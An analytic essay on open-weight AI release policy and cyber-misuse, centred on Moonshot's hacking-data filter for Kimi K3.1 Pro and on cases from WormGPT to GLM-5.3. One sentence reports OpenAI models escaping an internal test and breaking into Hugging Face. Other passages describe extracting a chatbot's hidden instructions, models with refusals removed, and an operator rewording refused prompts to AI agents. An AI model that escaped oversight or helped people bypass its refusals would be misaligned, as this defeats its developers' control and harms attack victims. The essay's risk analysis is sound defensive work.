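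That way of counting may understate the filter's effect, because the unfiltered model had little room left to improve. The filter doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. UK AISI and CAISI compare models by their odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, which gives more weight to differences near the top of a test's scoring range. K3's odds were 0.5, the filtered model's about 4.3 and the unfiltered model's about 9.5. On a logarithmic scale of these odds, the filter removed a little over a quarter of the gain, and the filtered model was still good at hacking.

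The filter may also have done less than either figure suggests. Maier does not give the number of tasks, but 21 is the smallest number that produces all four scores, though 42 or 63 would also fit. If there were only 21, the filter's whole effect was a difference of two tasks, which could easily be due to luck.

Even so, few developers have published anything as informative as Moonshot's comparison of similar versions of one model, with and without the hacking data. Maier suggests that other developers could be asked for the same comparison, which would be a reasonable request.

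K3.1 Pro's score of 81% does not mean that it can break into four out of five programs. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of the 41 in ExploitBench, so Moonshot's tasks were probably much easier than ExploitBench's. Real attackers also have to find a flaw, reach a machine that has it and avoid detection.

### Putting the data back

The comparison does not cover what happens when someone fine-tunes the released model on hacking material. Maier describes the test in some detail and mentions no such experiment. OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for hacking achieved little, but that result may not apply to K3.1 Pro, because it is much better at long technical tasks.

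Fine-tuning matters less here than it did for the filters in earlier cases, though, because most of the ability is available without it. An attacker who fully reversed Moonshot's filter would gain 9.5 points on this test.

The size of the model is probably a bigger obstacle to casual abuse. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome, puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. No ordinary home computer can run that, and for K3 Moonshot had recommended at least 64 specialised chips. Hobbyists therefore can't run the model on their own graphics cards, as they did with Stable Diffusion to make fake nudes. A government or a well-funded criminal group could rent the hardware. Smaller users can go to companies that host open models, and those companies can watch for abuse if they choose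 to.

The filter does not seem to have left K3.1 Pro poor at programming. It beat DeepSeek's model on nine of the ten coding tests that 问舟 lists, but DeepSeek's model did better on the exploit test. This pattern would be expected if the filter had reduced hacking ability in particular. The list has no scores for the unfiltered version, so any loss in ordinary coding ability cannot be measured from it.

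### A limit that moves

Moonshot also says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). According to Maier, the company offers as evidence of K3.1 Pro's compliance that the model remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

The rule's limit on ability depends on the best closed model on the market. Suppose that model solves 40% of a set of exploit tasks in January, and the best one in December solves 95%. An open model that solves 80% would break the rule in January and satisfy it in December. Some of the software it can attack will be better protected by then, but the model will be just as useful for attacking a company that hasn't updated its systems.

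Moonshot's own releases show how much the rule allows. K3 and K3.1 Pro came out just over three months apart and both fit the rule, although the score on the exploit test rose from 33.3% to 81.0%. UK AISI and CAISI had found K3 well behind the leading closed models, so Moonshot could have released a model much better at hacking in July without breaking the rule.

A moving limit has some merit, because a developer that stopped at K3's level today would deny defenders a useful tool while attackers used DeepSeek's model instead. OpenAI applied the same marginal-risk reasoning to gpt-oss.

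But OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with other open models, while Moonshot's word "absolute" includes closed ones. This makes Moonshot's restriction weaker, because closed models come with safeguards, which UK AISI and CAISI had to switch off to measure what the American models could do. No developer monitors someone running K3.1 Pro on rented chips, so an open model can add a lot to what attackers can do even if it trails the best closed model by three months. Three months is also much less than the 6 to 12 months usually estimated for NTIA's "policymaking runway".

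By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro also passes the stricter comparison. The unfiltered version would have scored higher than DeepSeek's open model on the exploit test, and the filtered version scores lower. This is the best argument that the filter achieved something. It is less clear that Moonshot's own rule required the filter, because neither Maier nor Constantin gives the closed models' scores. If those models solved 95% of the tasks, for example, Moonshot could have released the unfiltered version without breaking the rule.

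Moonshot defends open release by arguing that it lets more organisations check their own software, including old systems that are rarely reviewed. It also thinks that such abilities should spread gradually. The first argument is sound, but the filter reduces the benefit it describes. A defender looking for a flaw in an old payroll system needs much the same skill as a thief, so the filter makes the model less useful to both. Owners of old systems are also the slowest to install fixes, so a model that finds flaws in these systems may help attackers for longer.

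### What else could explain the filter

Constantin reports that Moonshot said it removed the data to limit misuse of the open release and to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. The accounts by Maier and AsiaOne agree. These reasons concern misuse that Moonshot predicted, and they would apply equally if nobody had ever used K3 in an attack.

Somebody may have misused K3, since its weights had been public for about three months. But the accounts of this decision record no such misuse, so there is no stated or inferred link between misuse of K3 and the filter. Like gpt-oss and Muse Spark, K3.1 Pro was a release shaped by its developer's own tests.

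Moonshot's tests are enough to explain why it removed the data. The company saw hacking ability rise during training, found the data responsible and removed some of it. The British and American assessment may have encouraged Moonshot to investigate, because three months earlier it had drawn attention to K3's hacking ability and weak safeguards. Moonshot evidently did not hold back K3 itself in response to the assessment.

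Fear of AI-aided hacking was widespread by the autumn. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of disclosures of serious flaws in popular software, which people had started calling "Black October". The name caught on in the same week as Moonshot's announcement, and a company chooses its training data well before it finishes a model. The disclosures could have affected how prominently Moonshot described the filter, but they came too late to have caused Moonshot to use it.

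The same objection applies to China's draft export controls. In mid-October the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or alters malware, and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. AsiaOne reports that the draft cites risks to critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. The draft was still open for public comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week later. Unless Moonshot had advance notice, the proposal cannot explain its decision about training data.

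The draft could still matter for the next model. It restricts kinds of technology regardless of where the frontier is, so a Chinese developer might follow Moonshot's rule and still break the law. It is uncertain whether the controls would cover a general model that is also good at finding security flaws. A company that uploads its weights to an American website has a clear reason to want to be able to show that it removed the hacking material.

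US pressure on Moonshot began earlier, in July, when the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. Removing hacking data doesn't address that accusation, but it might weaken the case for restricting Chinese models as a security threat, and Moonshot had seen how American officials reacted to K3. The timing is consistent with US pressure having influenced the decision, though nothing in Moonshot's reported reasons suggests that it did.

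The filter also did little to reduce the model's commercial value. Most of Moonshot's customers want a model that writes and repairs software, and the company kept the training for that. Very few need one that can take over a Linux machine. Moonshot therefore didn't need a strong motive to filter the data, and several mild worries about regulators, reputation and real attacks could have been enough.

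## Reported misuse after which no change is on record

Moonshot, Microsoft and Stability AI are easy to study because each changed something and said so. Looking only at such companies would make developers seem more responsive than they are. Other developers have released new models on similar or looser terms after their earlier models were found in criminal tools and military projects.

It is harder to show that a developer changed nothing than to show that it changed something, because some changes are never made public. Nobody outside Moonshot would have known about its hacking filter if the company had not announced it. A developer could also quietly drop a dataset or hold back a model for a month, and its licence would not show it. The cases below therefore show only what developers did in public.

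### Criminal chatbots

In July 2023 the email-security company SlashNext reported that someone was selling access to a chatbot called WormGPT on a hacking forum. The seller said it was based on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice and found the result persuasive. The seller closed the service in August, complaining about the publicity and saying that anyone could get the same results by tricking ChatGPT.

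The evidence that WormGPT used GPT-J was the seller's claim. SlashNext tested the tool but did not identify a company that had paid a fake invoice. But someone was selling an open model for use in crime, which is observed misuse even without a known victim.

EleutherAI could do little about WormGPT. GPT-J was already two years old, and its Apache 2.0 licence lists no forbidden uses. The data filtering that EleutherAI later tested with the UK AI Security Institute would hardly have affected WormGPT, because writing a fraudulent invoice email requires only ordinary business English.

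In June 2025 Cato Networks, another security company, described two newer chatbots sold under the WormGPT name. It got one to reveal its hidden instructions, which mentioned Mixtral, the model that Mistral had released over BitTorrent. The other appeared to run on Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, through xAI's own servers. Criminals were therefore selling much the same product on an open model and a hosted one. Only xAI could close the seller's account, because people can run Mixtral without an account with Mistral.

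After the report on the Mixtral chatbot, Mistral continued to publish models under Apache 2.0, including Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. A licence term banning fraud would not have deterred someone already selling a tool for fraud, so the unchanged licence is weak evidence of how seriously Mistral took the report.

### DeepSeek and Qwen in military projects

Reuters reported in October 2025 on Chinese patents, research papers and purchasing records that mentioned DeepSeek's models. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented a self-driving military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology. Reuters also found a dozen 2025 tenders from the Chinese armed forces that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A tender records what an army wants to buy, so these documents are better evidence of interest than of working weapons.

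DeepSeek's licences had become looser by then. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, according to a timeline by Lambert (2026) in *Open Language Models*. The original V3 licence prohibited military use, but DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which has no such clause, and used the same licence for V3.2 in December 2025. Building a military system on R1 is therefore within its terms, whereas Meta could call the Chinese military's work on ChatBIT unauthorised.

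DeepSeek dropped the clause before the military reports appeared, so they cannot explain the change. A standard licence with few conditions attracts businesses, which is probably enough to explain it. DeepSeek may also not have regarded the military work as misuse. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. If that is right, DeepSeek had nothing to correct, although the same work done with Llama would count as misuse.

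### Gemma leaves AI Studio

In October 2025, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google that its open-weight model Gemma had invented a criminal accusation against her, and she called this defamation. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. It said that Gemma was meant for developers and that non-developers had been asking it factual questions.

Developers could still reach Gemma through Google's API, and the weights remained available to download. Google had acted within days on the one part of the problem it could easily control. The case shows how a developer can visibly withdraw an open model while leaving nearly every way of using it in place. It is not evidence about how Google responds to criminals, because a false answer is a fault in the model rather than misuse by a person.

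### Where reports of misuse go

Meta's use policy for Llama gives an email address for reporting violations, and web pages for reporting risky output and security bugs. The policy does not promise a reply or a public summary. Meta's explanations of its later releases, from the Llama 3.2 policy to the card for Muse Glimmer, do not attribute any change to a report made through these channels. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many messages the address receives or whether anyone on the release team reads them.

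Microsoft came closer to publishing such information when it promised quarterly statistics on abuse of VibeVoice, but it withdrew the model's code within eleven days. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish accounts of criminals and government hackers they have caught using their hosted models. A developer of open models has no comparable logs, but it could publish a yearly count of the misuse reports it received, sorted by type, and note any changes it made as a result.

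Even a well-run reporting channel would miss a lot of misuse. The recipient of a fraudulent email does not know which model wrote it, and security companies usually publish their findings on their own websites, where the findings also serve as advertising. A developer that relies on incoming reports will hear mainly from people who already know which model was involved.

The company that hosts a model for download may be better placed to act. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October the site took down a modified version of the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model, which the uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Similar models stayed online, including some from the same uploader, and Hugging Face did not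 answer when asked why it had removed only that one.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but whether that covers a model that simply never refuses is less clear. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the tool turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but thought that offering the finished product to everyone raised a separate concern. Woodward's argument is stronger for a model whose own page advertises it for attacks, while Weidmann's is stronger for the thousands of other models that never refuse, which people may want for fiction, medical questions or legitimate security work.

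By November the uploader was also offering an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, whose official weights had been public for only a week.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, had notice of concerns about its models before it released GLM-5.3. In June 2026 two security companies found its predecessor, GLM-5.2, about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering software flaws, according to Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment, and it released the more capable GLM-5.3 in August.

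On 29 September Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". They compared its hacking ability with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. They thought GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

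Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It also knew the subject unusually well, because it had spent months watching what a similar model could do. But both the June and September findings came from tests, so Z.ai's decision to go ahead in August is not a case of ignoring observed misuse.

### Lambert's argument and his second thoughts

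Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had been sceptical of warnings about open-weight models for some time. In his April post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called the prospect of an open model at Mythos's level more nuanced than earlier scares, because the danger to computer systems was real and present, while many fears about GPT-4 had been hypothetical.

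In a post that *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) dates to 6 October, Lambert argued that the model GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos alarming, and that its weights had been public for more than a month with "little public evidence that much has changed". He also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself. He expected that such a release would have led to more security incidents and accelerated existing trouble, but not caused a new kind of disaster. He wrote that people who warned that open models would cripple computer infrastructure had made a falsifiable prediction and were on course to be wrong.

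A month is a short time for this test, because criminals need time to learn a new tool and victims often discover a break-in long after it happened. The type of harm matters more than the short period. If an open model had brought down hospitals or power grids, everyone would have noticed, even if investigators couldn't identify the model, but a moderate rise in successful break-ins could easily go unnoticed or be blamed on something else. Lambert's evidence therefore counts against the most dramatic forecasts but is much less informative about ordinary crime.

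A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed later that month, including PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and that he was not an expert on security. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the expensive, forced change he now expected in how the industry maintains its software. He also said he should have given more credit to the people in AI safety who had soberly predicted a period of instability.

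Lambert cited two statements as examples of exaggeration. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert found it more reasonable that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos as attackers gained ways into almost all software. He conceded that some chaos had arrived, so far mainly for companies running large digital products.

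The October disclosures are poor evidence about open models in particular. A disclosure means someone found and reported a flaw, and defenders had already spent months searching for flaws with the help of closed models. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Some of the October disclosures may have come from this kind of work. In December, people still disagreed about whether October had been a real emergency or an overreaction, the question Irei (2026) poses in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

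On the day Lambert published his second thoughts, the research group Epoch AI reported an experiment with GLM-5.3. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that the model produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox they tested but failed against Chrome. They made no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

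The Firefox result weakens the claim that GLM-5.3 changed nothing, because the model gave people an ability that had previously required skill, time or access to a restricted model. The result came from a test, though, and Lambert pointed out that a real attacker would also have to get people to visit a malicious website, and that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. His claim was about what attackers had done by early October, so a laboratory result from the end of that month can't refute it.

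### Were October's attacks traced to open models?

Investigators found AI tools behind real attacks that month. On 25 October attackers used PHP2Shell and a Linux flaw to take full control of 25 servers, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*, 2026). Dream, the Israeli security company that investigated, suspected a group linked to China. The attackers had identified about 19,000 firewalls on the internet and narrowed them down to 240 targets, so they succeeded against roughly one in ten.

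According to files recovered by Dream, the attackers had configured a hacking program to use models from DeepSeek and from Moonshot's Kimi series. Both companies publish weights. The attackers had also installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The consistent style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them, but style alone does not identify the model.

The connection to open weights is therefore partial. DeepSeek and Moonshot also sell hosted access, which the attackers could have used instead of downloading a model. In that case, the two companies could look for the attack in their own logs, as OpenAI or Anthropic would. If the attackers did download a Kimi model, it must have been K3 or older, since Moonshot did not publish the weights of K3.1 Pro until November.

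The link is weaker still in a ransomware case that the same site covered two days before the PHP2Shell attack. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator who worked with two ransomware groups and targeted an estimated 62 organisations. AI agents carried out the break-ins while a person approved each step. The security company SOCRadar found records of 8,257 messages in 133 sessions.

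SOCRadar described the models only as commercial ones accessed through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to both open and closed models. When a model refused a request, the operator reworded it instead of switching to another model. This suggests the operator did not need a model stripped of its safeguards, though thousands were free to download.

Neither case gives open-weight developers a clear finding to act on. The accounts of the two attacks do not mention Z.ai. One of them names DeepSeek and Moonshot, along with a competitor's closed product, but includes no evidence that either company's models wrote the exploit.

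### Why a developer might not react

One possible reason is that the reported misuse has caused little serious harm. This explanation fits the older cases best. The first WormGPT lasted a few months, and SlashNext documented a persuasive email but no resulting loss. A small research group that hears about one criminal chatbot built on a two-year-old model has no obvious reason to redesign its next release. The explanation fits the autumn of 2026 less well, when attackers were getting into government-affiliated networks with some help from AI, though nobody could say how much of that help came from open models.

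Developers can also argue that their model adds little to what is already available. WormGPT's seller made that argument about ChatGPT, and the PHP2Shell attackers had open and closed tools on the same machines. A few months earlier, in July, closed models had caused one of the year's most serious incidents with no criminal involved. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face said it detected the break-in only with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model had refused.

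The argument was weaker for GLM-5.3 when it came out, because a criminal who wanted to use a model without supervision could not have found an equally strong one elsewhere. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks it first among open models at hacking and six to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap between open and closed models has also been shrinking, according to UK AI Security Institute findings summarised in July in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). A smaller gap gives software companies less time to prepare.

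Developers see little of the misuse that occurs, which probably explains more than either of these. Investigators learned which tools the October attackers used only because the attackers left files where others could find them, and more careful criminals would not have left them there. If a developer learns about one case in a hundred, its next release will reflect that one case at most. It can also truthfully say it knows of no serious misuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The developer has little incentive to look harder, because finding misuse would create pressure to act.

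Developers also risk losing users to competitors if they withhold their weights or weaken their models, since Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish models within weeks of one another. American companies have an interest in open models too. In July 2026 Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging the US government not to ban them, and OpenAI and Google signed later. Anthropic did not join the industry's new alliance for open-source security tools, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not support a ban. He wanted the government to test all models above a certain level of ability, open or closed, before release.

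Commercial motives also affect who reports misuse. Lawfare points out that capable open models undermine the business of America's leading AI companies. It cites a source, described by Axios as close to the Trump administration, who said those companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. A developer of open models may therefore dismiss a report of misuse as a rival's marketing. It would be wrong to do so without checking, because a finding can be accurate even if a competitor published it out of self-interest.

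Competition does not fully excuse inaction, though. Moonshot faced the same rivals as Z.ai when it removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro, apparently at little commercial cost. Banning all military use, or adding a filter that noticeably weakened a model's general abilities, would cost a developer more business. None of these Chinese companies has publicly tied such a step to misuse of an earlier model.
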